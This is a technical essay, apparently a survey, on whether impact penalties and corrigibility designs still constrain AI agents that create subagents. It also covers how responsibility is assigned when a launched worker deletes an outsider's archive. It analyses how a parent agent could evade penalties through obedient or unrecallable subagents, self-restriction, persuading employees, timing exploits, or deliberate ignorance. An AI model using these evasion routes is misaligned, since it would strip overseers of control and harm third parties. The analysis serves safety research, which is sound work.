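An agent penalized for losing options can't escape the penalty in the same way by creating another agent. Armstrong moves the red button so that the parent starts 15 turns away, which makes V about 0.21, and penalizes only drops in V below that level. He also removes the legs from the box of parts, so the parent has to give up its own legs to build a second robot that can walk.

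If the second robot is independent, the parent cannot avoid the penalty. If the second robot does not reach the red button within 15 turns, V is below 0.21 and the penalty applies. If it does, it uses up the button's one-time reward, so V falls to zero and stays there.

The parent can avoid the penalty by building a second robot that obeys it. The parent can't walk, but it could order the second robot onto the red button, so V stays high. The parent is then free to send the second robot straight to the blue button. This hardly defeats the penalty's purpose, since the designer wanted the parent to remain able to reach the red button, and it still can through the second robot.

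The contrast holds outside these layouts too, because of a simple ordering. Take the expected reward on any one auxiliary goal:

result of what the two really do ≤ best the parent could do ≤ best the two could do together

The middle quantity is V, in which the parent chooses its best plan and the second robot responds as programmed. The first inequality holds because the parent's real plan is one of its options. The second holds because two robots that both pursue the auxiliary goal can do at least as well as when only the parent pursues it.

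A penalty on losses sets a lower bound on V. The pair's combined power is at least V, so the pair can't become too weak. A penalty on gains sets an upper bound on V. What the two robots actually achieve is at most V, which is why the second robot can't simply press the red button. But what they could achieve together can exceed V and grow without limit, so the penalty doesn't prevent the growth in power that concerns people who worry about AI systems becoming too powerful.

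Turner and colleagues penalize changes in both directions, so the parent has to keep the real result low and its potential up. Armstrong compares this to someone who must never have much cash but must always be able to get more. That person can spend the cash and keep a bank card.

In the grid world, suppose the parent has given its only legs to the second robot, and the baseline has the red button eight turns away. The parent's V stays at 0.43 if the second robot remains within eight squares of the button and is ready to go there on the parent's order, but always takes eight turns to do it. The parent needs just enough control to preserve its old abilities without adding new ones. In Armstrong's extreme case, the second robot is in effect the parent with fewer restrictions. The parent is sealed inside it, and it has promised to obey the parent in certain circumstances, none of which will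 ever happen.

### Which measures survive

In Armstrong's summary, whether a created agent neutralizes the penalty depends on both the baseline and the measure. With the stepwise inaction baseline, it neutralizes every kind of penalty, though this applies to the version without ordinary rollouts. With the inaction baseline, it doesn't neutralize a non-indexical measure, which scores the state of the world regardless of who changed it, or an indexical measure that penalizes only lost power. It "mostly" neutralizes an indexical measure that penalizes gains in power.

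With the inaction baseline, this means that two of the three published measures, "twenty billion questions" and relative reachability, still work even though an agent could build a subagent under either. The third, attainable utility preservation, mostly fails because its purpose was to limit the agent's power. Armstrong says only that an agent could "probably" build a suitable subagent under that measure.

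That "probably" is the weakest part of the case. With many auxiliary goals, the second robot has to keep the parent's prospects steady on all of them at once. The parts it uses and the space it takes up may also affect those prospects, so it would have to compensate for those effects too. Armstrong answers that an intelligent robot can satisfy many conditions at once, and that a human has already found ways to do it in simple cases. The penalty also needn't be exactly zero, since almost any useful act carries some penalty and the parent needs only a smaller one. These are good reasons to expect a very capable agent to succeed, but not a proof. They also assume that the parent knows exactly what the second robot will do, which A could not know about a worker that runs on a language model.

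Naiff and Goel accept most of the analysis but are less reassured about relative reachability. A created agent doesn't break that measure directly, but it does let power grow, and a powerful enough agent can change the world a great deal while keeping all its old options open. For example, an agent that could rebuild any archive from its own hidden copies might delete the originals with little effect on its score, regardless of what happened to the firm that owned them. They expect growing power to do less damage to "twenty billion questions".

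### The boulder

An obvious remedy is to add the second robot's V to the parent's. When the second robot stands beside the red button, it could go south, and the parent could have programmed it to do so. Armstrong objects that the designer would first have to distinguish the created agents from everything else in the world, and then specify what each could have done instead.

The second robot only needs to go straight, so a mindless machine would be enough. In some settings the parent could just as well roll a boulder. Nobody would ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south as it passed the red button, because its momentum makes that impossible. The robot's program makes turning south just as impossible for the robot, and both the momentum and the program work through the laws of physics. Nothing in the formula distinguishes the two cases.

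The test from Kenton and colleagues can distinguish some of these cases. A robot passes as an agent if it would have taken another route had the buttons worked differently. A boulder fails the test, and a machine that only goes straight also fails when considered on its own.

The parent has more reason to build a machine with a fixed program than any other kind. If it could still rewrite the program of an almost finished robot, it could turn the robot towards the red button, and the parent's V might rise. Armstrong therefore has the parent write the program as early as possible and make it hard to change. A rule that counted only adaptable creations would miss this robot, but counting everything the parent set in motion would mean attributing choices to objects such as boulders.

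### Restrictions without a second robot

The parent can exploit the same weakness without building anything. Armstrong says the problem arises because these penalties depend on what the agent could do in the future. An agent can therefore reduce the penalty by restricting its own future actions.

Suppose the parent locks its steering so that it can't turn while it walks, then goes down the short corridor, past the red button and on to the blue one. It never becomes more able to reach the red button, because it can't turn towards it, so the penalty stays at zero without a second robot. The parent could equally restrict itself by changing its program or closing off some later opportunity.

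The parent loses nothing from the lock, since it never intended to turn south. An agent would normally have no reason to give anything up to remove an option it would never use. Here the parent has a reason, because the formula penalizes it for being able to turn south.

Some restrictions of this kind are welcome. If A asks for permission to delete files in one folder when it could have had access to the whole system, it has less power, and its score should reflect that. But A could also take full administrator rights and arrange for them to lapse if it started pursuing one of the auxiliary goals. Its Q_aux would stay at 0.6, although it could use the rights for anything else. The formula could give both arrangements the same score. Creating another agent is one way to make this second kind of restriction very precise, because the parent can limit itself severely while the other agent remains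 free to act.

### Persuading a person

Naiff and Goel point out that the agent could also persuade a human to do what it wants. They compare this with the problem of keeping an AI confined when it can talk to people outside. In the storage example, if A had no permission to delete an archive, it could write a report that convinces one of the firm's employees to do so.

As with the second robot, the result depends on how much control A has over the employee. If the employee would do anything A suggested, A could use the employee to pursue the auxiliary goals, so its measured power would rise. If A could persuade the employee to do only this one thing, its measured power might hardly change. A measure that covered every agent A created would still let A act through people in this way unless it covered people too.

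A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* thought the loophole came from failing to distinguish people from subagents, and gave the example of Alice and Bob, whose son Carl walks around and breaks a vase. Whether we hold the parents responsible depends on many things, including Carl's age. The commenter expected that a robust impact measure would likewise need to include many details about the world in which the agent works.

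Another commenter disagreed, arguing that simple measures already work in complex environments and that responsibility is a "red herring" in measuring impact. The SafeLife results give some support to the first claim for ordinary side effects, but those tests were not designed to examine agents that build other agents. The second claim is easier to accept for a non-indexical measure than for an indexical one, because applying an indexical measure to a parent and its creations requires the designer to decide whose abilities belong in the formula.

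## Can impact measures be repaired to cover created agents?

A designer who wants to close these loopholes has at least four options. The designer could base the penalty on something harder to manipulate, penalize the parent when it builds the new agent, score the two as one agent, or require the new agent to obey the parent's limits.

### Penalizing the agent for getting better at its own goal

Armstrong's parent robot can hold its V steady without hurting its performance on its task because the auxiliary goal is unrelated to that task. In 2020 Turner proposed dropping the auxiliary goal and measuring how well the agent could pursue its own goal instead. He reasoned that agents mostly gain power to achieve their own goals, so penalizing them for becoming better able to achieve those goals should remove their reason to gain power.

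V now stands for the most reward the agent could still earn on its task. Q(nothing) is the most it could earn if it did nothing for one step and then did its best. Turner's final version, which he numbered equation 5, has this penalty:

penalty = λ × max(0, expected V after the action − expected V after doing nothing) / (V now − Q(nothing))

The numerator leaves out any reward the agent collects in the current step, since otherwise the agent would be penalized for doing its job. It also ignores decreases, so an agent can use up a one-time reward or choose a mild plan without penalty. The denominator is what the agent loses by waiting one step; if it loses nothing, it waits. Dividing by this loss keeps the penalty from fading when a very capable agent's V hardly changes whatever it does.

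Suppose, ignoring discounting, that A could still save the firm 10 units of cost this month, and waiting a step would reduce that to 8. If A deletes a batch of useless files, it saves 2 now and can still save 8, the same V as after waiting, so the penalty is zero. If A takes administrator rights instead, it saves nothing now but can still save 10. The penalty is then λ × (10 − 8) / (10 − 8), or λ, which is generally the maximum.

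Turner expected this to remove the incentive to build a second robot. The parent would build such a robot to advance its own goal, but the robot could keep the penalty at zero only by holding down the parent's ability to pursue that goal. In a gridworld with an off switch, the agent disabled the switch at every λ up to 1 under an earlier version of the penalty, but only at λ of 0.125 or less under equation 5. The agent could not build a second robot in that gridworld, so the result does not directly test Turner's expectation.

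Armstrong and another critic, Ofer, found that a parent can use timing to get around equation 5. Suppose the parent needs five turns to build a second robot, the robot then needs nine turns to do the parent's task, and no other plan is as quick. The parent builds the robot to follow a rule. If the parent finishes the robot on turn 5, the robot holds the parent back for one turn and then starts work. If the parent finishes the robot on turn 6, the robot starts at once. Either way, the task is complete on turn 15.

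On each turn of construction, the formula compares working with pausing for one turn. V is the same in both cases, so the penalty is zero. The parent loses only one turn, which at a discount of 0.9 lowers the present value of a reward of 1 from about 0.23 to about 0.21. Once the robot exists, the parent stands still and its penalty stays at zero, as in the world with two buttons.

Turner largely agreed with Armstrong that an agent can undermine the measure by restricting its own future actions. But he saw a flaw in the way the formula measures inaction, and thought a better design could probably fix it. He said that earlier problems critics had called fatal had turned out to be solvable. He appealed to Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Four successes in four attempts, for example,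 would give 5/6. But the rule assumes that the next problem resembles the previous ones, and a problem that survives several rounds of repair is probably harder than average. Turner accepted that its survival was evidence of difficulty, but he didn't think it was strong evidence.

Even with a better definition of inaction, equation 5 would penalize gains in power but not reward that the agent collects immediately. As Evan Hubinger pointed out to Turner, it is therefore safe only if it is safe for the agent to grab as much reward as it can in a single step. If A could delete another firm's archive in one step and be rewarded for the space it saved, equation 5 would not penalize the deletion.

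### Charging the parent at creation

A more direct repair is to make A pay, when it launches a worker, for everything the worker will probably do:

charge = weight × expected impact of what the created agent does

In the storage example, the three workers' expected harm to outsiders was $30,000, and A would be charged the full amount at launch. Doing nothing afterwards wouldn't get any of it back. A would also gain nothing by making the workers impossible to recall, because the charge depends on what they do, whether or not A can control them.

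The small model has no end date, so its charge stays finite only if later months count for less. Suppose it causes an expected loss of $1,000 a month. If each month counts 0.99 times as much as the month before, the total is $100,000. At 0.9, it is $10,000. The designer has to choose this discount factor.

The forecast is another weak point, even if A makes it honestly. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, discusses the "optimizer's curse": even when estimates are right on average, the estimate for the option that looks best tends to be too optimistic. Suppose A considers ten ways to set up its workers, each with a true expected loss of $30,000. Each of A's estimates is independently $10,000 too high or $10,000 too low, with equal odds. A picks the setup with the lowest estimate. Unless all ten estimates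 are too high, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance, A pays for a loss of $20,000 instead of $30,000.

A statistician could correct for this by accounting for noise in the estimates. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the correction is often too hard to compute. The correction is also reliable only if the true state of the world is among the possibilities the statistician considered.

Another option is to have the designer set the risk estimates, so that the parent, A, can't choose favourable ones. Nayebi adds a "control meter" that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that humans have lost control. Each action raises the meter by an amount the designer has set for that action, plus a little noise. A corrigible agent, meaning one that accepts correction, may not take an action that it expects to raise the meter more than doing nothing would. But the action of launching a new agent includes that agent's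 code or instructions, so the designer would in effect have to rate every program that A might write.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) object to this kind of repair in *Corrigibility*, the paper that set out the problem of building an AI that accepts correction. They reject, for example, a penalty for constructing agents that have no shutdown button, because any such penalty gives the agent a reason to search for something that escapes the designer's definition. They consider a system that runs such a search to be badly designed even if the search fails. A penalty applied at creation would likewise give A a reason to look for things that do a worker's job without counting as a creation. The objection applies equally to equation 5 and to most other impact penalties, so it is a reason to prefer agents that don't want to evade the penalty, though nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

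### Scoring parent and creations as one agent

Armstrong's second robot could stand beside the red button without raising the parent's V. A joint score would replace the parent's V with the best that the parent and its creations could do together. With the second robot one square from the button, the joint V is 0.9. The baseline is 0.43, so the penalty of 0.47 returns, even though the parent stayed at home and can't give the robot orders.

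To apply this, the designer has to know which things are agents. The best candidate so far for identifying them is the causal test from Kenton and colleagues, which relies on experiments. In their example, a mouse runs on an icy floor. Three times in four, the mouse moves in the direction it chose, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. An experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips, then gives it time to learn. If the mouse wants the cheese, it starts choosing the opposite direction from before.

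Next, the experimenter breaks the link between where the mouse ends up and whether it gets the cheese. Changing the ice no longer affects the mouse's choice, so the mouse's goal was the cheese, and its position was only a means of getting it. An algorithm uses results like these to label decisions and goals, and then groups connected ones into agents.

Experiments on software are often easy to run. A designer could run a worker in many copies of the storage system, each with different prices and rules, and see whether its choices change. But the proof that the algorithm works assumes that agents respond optimally to every change, and a worker that runs on a language model won't always do so.

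Another of their examples supports joint scoring. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" takes the action with the highest prediction. If a modeler treats only the critic as an agent, the system seems to have no goal of changing the world, because the critic's only goal is accuracy. If the modeler treats the two as one agent, the system is clearly trying to influence the world to gain reward. Assessing A and a worker separately could hide a joint purpose in the same way.

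The grouping can also be wrong. When a human and a robot assistant share a goal, the algorithm labels all their decisions as belonging to one agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake to fix in future work. A joint score that relied on this grouping could merge A with the firm's staff, who also want to cut storage costs, or leave out a worker to which A had given a slightly different goal. The designer would need a separate record of who launched each agent.

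The results also depend on which variables the modeler includes. If the model leaves out a real decision, the algorithm labels the immediate effects of that decision as decisions instead. An investigator who left out the worker's choice might conclude that the storage system's list of files was a decision.

Even a perfect test would not answer Armstrong's boulder objection. A robot that can only walk straight ahead adds almost nothing to what the robot and its creator *could* do together. But its behavior is easy to predict, so a penalty at creation would suit it well. A designer could use both repairs, the joint score for flexible creations and the penalty for rigid ones.

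### Passing the limits on

The last repair is to require every created agent to follow the same rules as its creator. Soares and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of corrigibility. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps people's attempts to correct it or switch it off, and it should create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

They show that one well-known design fails this requirement. It is called utility indifference, and it aims to make an agent indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button. The agent has a normal score for its usual work and a shutdown score for stopping safely. If someone presses the button, the agent receives its shutdown score plus a correction:

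correction = expected normal score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if someone does

Suppose the agent is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site. If it takes the time to make the machines obey a shutdown command, its normal score is 99 and its shutdown score is 0. If it skips this work, its normal score is 100, but its shutdown score is −1,000,000 because the machines would keep going. With the correction added, the agent expects a score after the shutdown button is pressed of 0 + 99 = 99 if it did the work and −1,000,000 + 1,000,100 = 100 if it didn't. The correction cancels out the penalty for the disaster, so the agent skips the work. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however large the disaster.

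In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) tested improved designs in a simulated car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After people press a button to stop petrol production, it loses 2 for each new petrol car instead. The agent can lobby to delay the press. It can also build a second petrol line run by a sub-agent that either obeys or ignores stop signals. Both kinds of sub-agent cost the same.

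| Design | Second line it builds | Lobbies to delay the press? |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | stoppable | yes |
| Full indifference correction | either kind | no |
| Full correction plus a minimum standard | stoppable | no |
| 90% of the correction | stoppable | a little |

The uncorrected agent prefers a stoppable line because it would lose 20 per step after the press with an unstoppable one. The full correction removes both this incentive and the incentive to lobby. The minimum standard restores the incentive to keep the line stoppable by adding a penalty of 10,000 in any state where an agent following the post-press rules couldn't earn at least 5. These simulated agents could predict their toy world perfectly, so the results show what each design rewards, but not how well a real system would follow it.

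Holtman then describes a sub-agent that escapes the rule because it builds only petrol engines. The factory's score counts finished cars, so none of the four designs gives the agent a reason to make the engine line stoppable. A penalty for unstoppable sub-agents would have to define "sub-agent originally created by the agent" without loopholes. Holtman asks what should happen if the agent started and paid for a hobby club where people enjoy building engines for its cars. Pressing the button would presumably end the payments, but it is unclear whether the agent should also close the club, or stop its members from starting another with their own money.

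For the general case, Holtman expects advanced agents to already have an incentive to prefer sub-agents they can stop and redirect, because they can't be sure what they will need later. The claim that the design satisfies the rule on sub-agents depends on this incentive. Adding an impact penalty to the design could weaken the incentive, since in Armstrong's examples a penalty on power can reward a parent for building agents it can't call back.

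In 2025, Nayebi proved a theorem about agents that launch other agents. The agent has five aims, in strict order of priority: to defer to people, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, have a low impact and do its task. The low-impact part compares the agent's beliefs just before and just after an action, so it can miss what a new agent does later. The guarantee covers created agents because the launch action is defined to copy all five aims into them. Nayebi therefore assumes that created agents inherit the aims, and doesn't prove that a parent agent would choose to pass them on.

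The agent also has to wait for human approval before every action. If each of A's workers launched others until A had 39 descendants, as in the earlier example, someone would have to approve all 39 launches.

The theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that the agent will ever act without approval, lie or do something irreversible. That limit depends on the agent's errors in learning its aims and in planning, and it loosens as the task gets longer. With a discount factor of 0.9, those errors are multiplied by about 17 over 10 steps and about 1,700 over 50. At discount factors of 0.5 or more, the proof also requires the designer to cap rewards, because giving more weight to deference isn't enough.

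If attackers can rewrite an agent's aims, someone has to check the altered agent. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves if and only if some other program finishes running. A perfect checker could then tell whether any program will eventually finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, and Nayebi suggests that this could cover runs of thousands of tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process. The small model in the storage example could keep running for months after such a check ends.

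The wording of an inherited limit also matters. If a worker's copy of A's impact penalty still refers to A's abilities, the worker would be as free as Armstrong's second robot. If the copy refers to the worker instead, each worker gets its own allowance, so A and 39 descendants could together have 40 times the impact the designer meant to allow, unless they had to share one allowance.

### Successors that the parent can't predict

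All four repairs require someone to know what a created agent will do, or could do. Equation 5 and the joint score need an estimate of the best possible result once the agent exists. The charge at creation needs a forecast, and inherited limits need a check that the new agent will keep to them. Getting this knowledge becomes hard when the new agent is more capable than its maker, which is the central difficulty in robust delegation.

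Demski and Garrabrant describe an odd balance of power between an agent and the successor it builds. The first agent has all the power in that it decides exactly what the successor will be like, but the successor also has all the power because it is much more intelligent. If the first agent could work out every choice its successor would make, it would have little reason to build one. It therefore needs grounds for trusting choices it can't predict, a problem researchers call Vingean reflection. People do something similar when they plan a driving route through a new city and trust themselves to handle the details on the way.

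This kind of trust is hard to state in logic. An agent that trusts its successor because they reason alike would assume that anything the successor proves is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a reasoner which fully trusts its own proofs in this way can prove anything, including falsehoods. Agents that trust their future selves for no reason avoid the contradiction, but they may put a task off forever because they can always do it later. Demski and Garrabrant say that the existing solutions cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that stop once a result is good enough.

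An agent may also fail to pass on the limits on its behavior to the agents it creates. One proposed limit, quantilization, makes an agent choose at random from, say, the best 1% of a trusted set of actions, so that it rarely picks an extreme one. But an agent built this way has no special reason to build its successor the same way. An impact penalty could disappear in the same way unless the designer also gave the agent a reason to pass it on.

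These problems are milder for A, whose successor is smaller and cheaper than A. A could test the small model on thousands of old files and estimate how often it makes mistakes, without having to predict any particular choice. That estimate would be useful as long as next month's files resembled the old ones.

### Delegates that meet different problems

Created agents often face situations that their makers never would. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues account for this in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (December 2025), which analyzes when it is rational to delegate. They consider how accurate the delegate's beliefs are, how closely its goals match those of the person delegating, and its "reach", the options and problems it has access to.

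Their standard for trusting a delegate with every possible decision is very strict. Once you knew the delegate's beliefs and goals, you would have to agree with it about which of any two acts was better. Delegating a particular kind of task can make sense with much less agreement. They score each side by its expected losses from wrong decisions minus its expected gains from right ones, so a lower score is better. You should delegate if:

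delegate's score on the problems it would face ≤ your score on the problems you would face

In one example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and goals, and each decides whether to open boxes that may contain gains or losses. Alice can open three boxes, which average +2, 0 and −1.67. Bob can open those and two more, which average +2.5 and +5. Alice's score is −0.11 and Bob's is −1.57, where lower is better, so Alice should delegate to Bob even though he is no better at deciding. She should still delegate if he charges a small enough fee. A delegate's wider access can also harm her, because the delegate may run into much worse problems than any she would have faced.

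The same point applies to forecasts of what a created agent will do. Suppose A has handled only the firm's own files and has rarely made a mistake. If A creates a worker with wider access, the worker may encounter archives that other firms rely on, so A's record is weak evidence of the worker's risk. A penalty applied at creation should be based on the files the worker will encounter.

Herrmann and colleagues also count only the delegator's gains and losses. By their rule, using a worker that deletes an outsider's archive could be very worthwhile for the firm, which had no use for the archive and saves the cost of storing it. To use the rule in an impact measure, a designer would have to add outsiders' losses to the score.

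## When is the maker a cause of what its creation does?

Once the archive is gone, we can ask whether A's launch caused the loss. The usual starting point is the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act.

The but-for test misses causes when several were each enough to produce the harm. Suppose all three workers send a command to delete the archive at the same moment. If any one of them had not sent it, the other two commands would still have deleted the archive, so by this test no worker caused the loss. Philosophers call such a harm overdetermined.

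The test also counts too many things as causes. The archive would have survived if A had not launched the workers. But it would also have survived if the firm had never asked A to cut costs, or if nobody had made the processors that A runs on.

### Actual cause

*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, starts from a definition of causation that Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed in 2001, which deals with the first problem. An act is an actual cause of an outcome if the outcome would depend on the act once we changed some other facts. To test worker 1, we imagine that workers 2 and 3 sent no command. What happens to the archive then depends on worker 1's command, so that command is an actual cause. The same reasoning applies to the other two workers.

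We can remove backups that hide an act's effect, but only if the outcome still happens when the act does.

Now suppose that worker 1's command arrives first and the other two find nothing to delete. Worker 2 did not cause the loss, even though its command would have deleted the archive if workers 1 and 3 had done nothing. For worker 2 to be a cause, the loss must also still follow when we keep the steps between its command and the loss as they really were. Its command deleted nothing, and if we hold that fixed while imagining that workers 1 and 3 did nothing, the archive survives.

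### Degrees of responsibility

An act either is an actual cause or isn't. Chockler and Halpern add a number that shows how close the outcome came to depending on it:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the act. An act that is not a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

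When all three workers delete the archive at once, any one worker's command would matter only if the other two held back, so each worker's degree of responsibility is 1/3. A launched all three, and the archive would have survived if it hadn't, so A's degree is 1. With nine workers, each worker's degree would be 1/9 and A's would still be 1, so a parent can't reduce its own degree by spreading the work over more creations.

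The figure of 1/3 depends on which changes we allow. If we allow a world where A launched nobody but worker 1 somehow deleted the archive anyway, one change is enough to make worker 1 decisive, and its degree rises to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern describe a stricter version of the definition that lets us exclude such unreasonable worlds.

A's degree depends on treating the launch as one act. If A launches the workers with three separate tool calls, each call has a degree of 1/3. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) uses a version that scores agents rather than single acts. This version counts how many of the acts that make up a cause belong to the agent. All three calls belong to A, so A gets 3/3, or 1.

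They also found that an agent can lower its degree of responsibility by planning more harm. Suppose A launches a batch of workers at noon and intends to launch another at three o'clock if the archive is still there. The first launch makes a difference only if we cancel the second, so A's degree falls to 1/2. In their example, an assassin who would have poisoned a glass later gets half the responsibility of one who planned only one attempt. They fix this by leaving the agent's own acts out of the count of other changes needed for the act to matter, which restores the degree to 1.

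### When the archive was doomed anyway

A's degree does fall if something unconnected with A would also have deleted the archive. Suppose the storage company's purge of old files reaches the archive at the same moment as the workers' commands. A's launch would make a difference only if the purge failed, so A's degree is 1/2. The purge's degree is also 1/2, because the purge would be decisive if A had launched no workers. Each worker's degree is 1/4.

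If the purge was not due until that night, the workers deleted the archive first and the purge is not a cause. A's degree of responsibility could be 1 or 1/2, depending on which hypothetical cases we allow. It is 1 if we remove A's launch but hold fixed that the purge deleted nothing, because the archive then survives. But a reliable purge would have deleted the archive if the workers had not. If we rule out cases where the purge runs and misses the archive, we also have to cancel the purge, and that one additional change makes A's degree 1/2. Chockler and Halpern reach the same two answers for a child whose rock breaks a bottle just before another child's rock would have.

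### Everyone upstream

The degrees don't solve the problem of breadth. The firm's request and the making of the processors were both as decisive as A's launch, so all three have a degree of 1. The degrees needn't add up to 1, because they aren't shares of a total.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews one way to narrow the list of causes, which is to consider what is normal. Roughly, we don't call an act a cause if showing that it mattered would require imagining a stranger world than the real one. A world without processors is stranger than ours, so their maker doesn't count as a cause. But launching workers is also normal in 2026, so this refinement could excuse A too. To count A as a cause, an investigator would have to identify something less ordinary, such as telling the workers to delete files without checking who else used them. Courts apply a different limit,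 proximate cause, which requires a cause to be close enough to the harm for the law to hold someone responsible.

### What the parent believed

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame narrows the list in another way. It is the agent's expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before it acted:

blame = sum over possible situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

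"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" gives an example in which ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman who fired the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

If A thought there was a 10% chance that its launch would lead to the deletion of the archive, its blame is 0.1. Suppose A also thought that, if this happened, there was a 50% chance that the purge would happen at the same moment. Its blame would then be 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.075.

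The company that trained A's base model had almost no reason to expect the loss of this particular archive, so its blame for that loss is close to 0. But its blame depends on how we describe the harm. If the company expected its customers to make 1,000 launches, each with an independent 1% chance of destroying something valuable, it should have been more than 99.99% sure that at least one would. Its blame for the fact that some customer's agent destroyed something valuable is therefore close to 1.

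### The incentive not to look

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that weigh both their expected rewards and the responsibility they may incur. Such an agent has a reason to lower its responsibility score by any available means, including by remaining ignorant.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the workers will delete an archive another firm relies on, and A can check a log beforehand to learn whether they will. A's blame is 1 if it learns from the log that they will and launches them anyway, and 0.1 if it launches them without checking. If the designer penalizes A by the amount of its blame, but only after a harm, A's average penalty per launch is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 if it always checks and launches regardless, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if it never checks. A could avoid the penalty entirely by checking and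 not launching when the log shows a problem, but it would then lose the reward for the job.

The designer could remove this advantage by applying the penalty at every launch, whether or not harm follows. The average would then be 0.1 with or without the check, if A's estimates are accurate. If A wrongly estimated the chance of harm at zero, it would still receive no penalty.

Some philosophers accept that this kind of ignorance excuses people. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (2025) adopts philosopher Rik Peels's view that we have a full moral excuse if we believed something false or never considered the matter, but only a partial excuse if we considered it and suspended judgment. This may be fair for people, but applying it to an AI whose designer chooses what it considers would reward building an agent that never thinks about outsiders.

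*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) has a similar weakness. It holds an agent responsible only if the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by doing something else. If A were convinced that the archive was doomed, it would not be held responsible, even if it had poor reasons for thinking so.

Delegation also makes it easy for A to keep itself ignorant. A worker may learn that another firm uses the archive but leave this out of its summary, and A can make such omissions more likely by asking for short summaries.

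We can fix this by calculating blame from what the agent should have known. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it can kill people with high blood pressure. Given what the doctor believed, the degree of blame for the patient's death is 0. But the danger was well documented, and a simple test would have revealed the patient's blood pressure. Given what the doctor should have known, the degree of blame is high. Similarly, if A should have read the log, its blame is 1 whether or not it did.

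Someone still has to decide what A should have checked. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) offers a test for wilful blindness in companies, which means deliberately avoiding a fact that one strongly suspects. The evidence is that the company deliberately chose not to run a cheap procedure that would almost certainly have established the fact. For less flagrant cases, a designer could compare the cost of a check with the loss it would prevent. With the earlier expected loss of $10,000 per worker, a check that would prevent half of it is worth up to $5,000, and reading a log costs far less.

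### Does the worker's own choice break the chain?

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* that a later person's choice can relieve an earlier one of responsibility. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on English criminal law, explains that the later act must be "free, deliberate, and informed". The later person must also intend to exploit the situation and not be acting in concert with the first. In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, someone throws a lighted cigarette near a forest. Just as the fire is about to go out, another person deliberately pours oil on it. On their view, only the second person caused the forest to burn down.

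Even by this standard, the worker's choice would probably not relieve A. The worker was carrying out A's instruction, and if A left the other firm out of the task message, the worker's choice was not informed. The causal chain might break if a worker knew who relied on the archive and deleted it for its own purposes.

Chockler and Halpern think the forest case depends on what the second person would have done without the first fire. If that person would have burned the forest anyway, the cigarette was not a cause. If seeing the fire prompted that person to use the oil, both people were causes. They put the first person's degree of responsibility at 1/2 in that case, but their own definition seems to give 1, since the second person would not have used the oil without the cigarette. This matters for A because a figure of 1/2 would mean that a worker's choice halves the parent's share of responsibility.

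*Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that Hart and Honoré's rule fits the decided cases badly. In one case, a police officer shot at a suspect and killed the person the suspect was using as a shield. The officer's act was voluntary enough to make the police liable for negligence, but it did not relieve the suspect of responsibility for the death. In another, a woman threw acid over a sleeping former lover, leaving him in constant pain. When doctors ruled out any improvement, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it was lawful. His request was deliberate and informed, but the article argues that she still caused his death. The Court of Appeal let the jury decide whether his suicide had been reasonably foreseeable, and the jury did not convict her of murder.

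The article favors an answer from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. On his view, the more we could have expected a later act, the less it breaks the causal chain from the first person's act to the outcome, even if the later act was fully voluntary. The strength of the first person's push also matters. An extraordinary reaction to a slight remark mostly reflects the character of the person who reacted, but if almost anyone would have reacted that way, the reaction is also attributable to the first person. A slight push doesn't count in favor of someone who knowingly exploits another's weakness.

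Investigators can measure how predictable an action was much more directly for AI workers than for people. They could give the same model the same instruction in 100 copies of the storage system. If 90 copies of the worker delete the archive, A's instruction explains most of what happened. If only one does, that worker's own choices explain more of the deletion. But a parent that launches thousands of workers should expect some of them to make rare choices, so a low rate doesn't fully excuse the parent.

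Ordinary judgments don't follow either theory exactly. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers finds support in experimental psychology for the two principles behind Hart and Honoré's account, that people look for causes in abnormal events and in choices. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that when two parts of one AI system contributed to a harm, participants saw the part nearer the harm as more of a cause. If only one agent intended the harm, participants saw that agent as more of a cause and blamed it more, however far it was from the outcome. So when nobody intended harm, people might hold the worker more responsible than A, while Chockler and Halpern's formula gives the worker a responsibility of 1/3 and A a responsibility of 1.

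### Dividing a loss among agents

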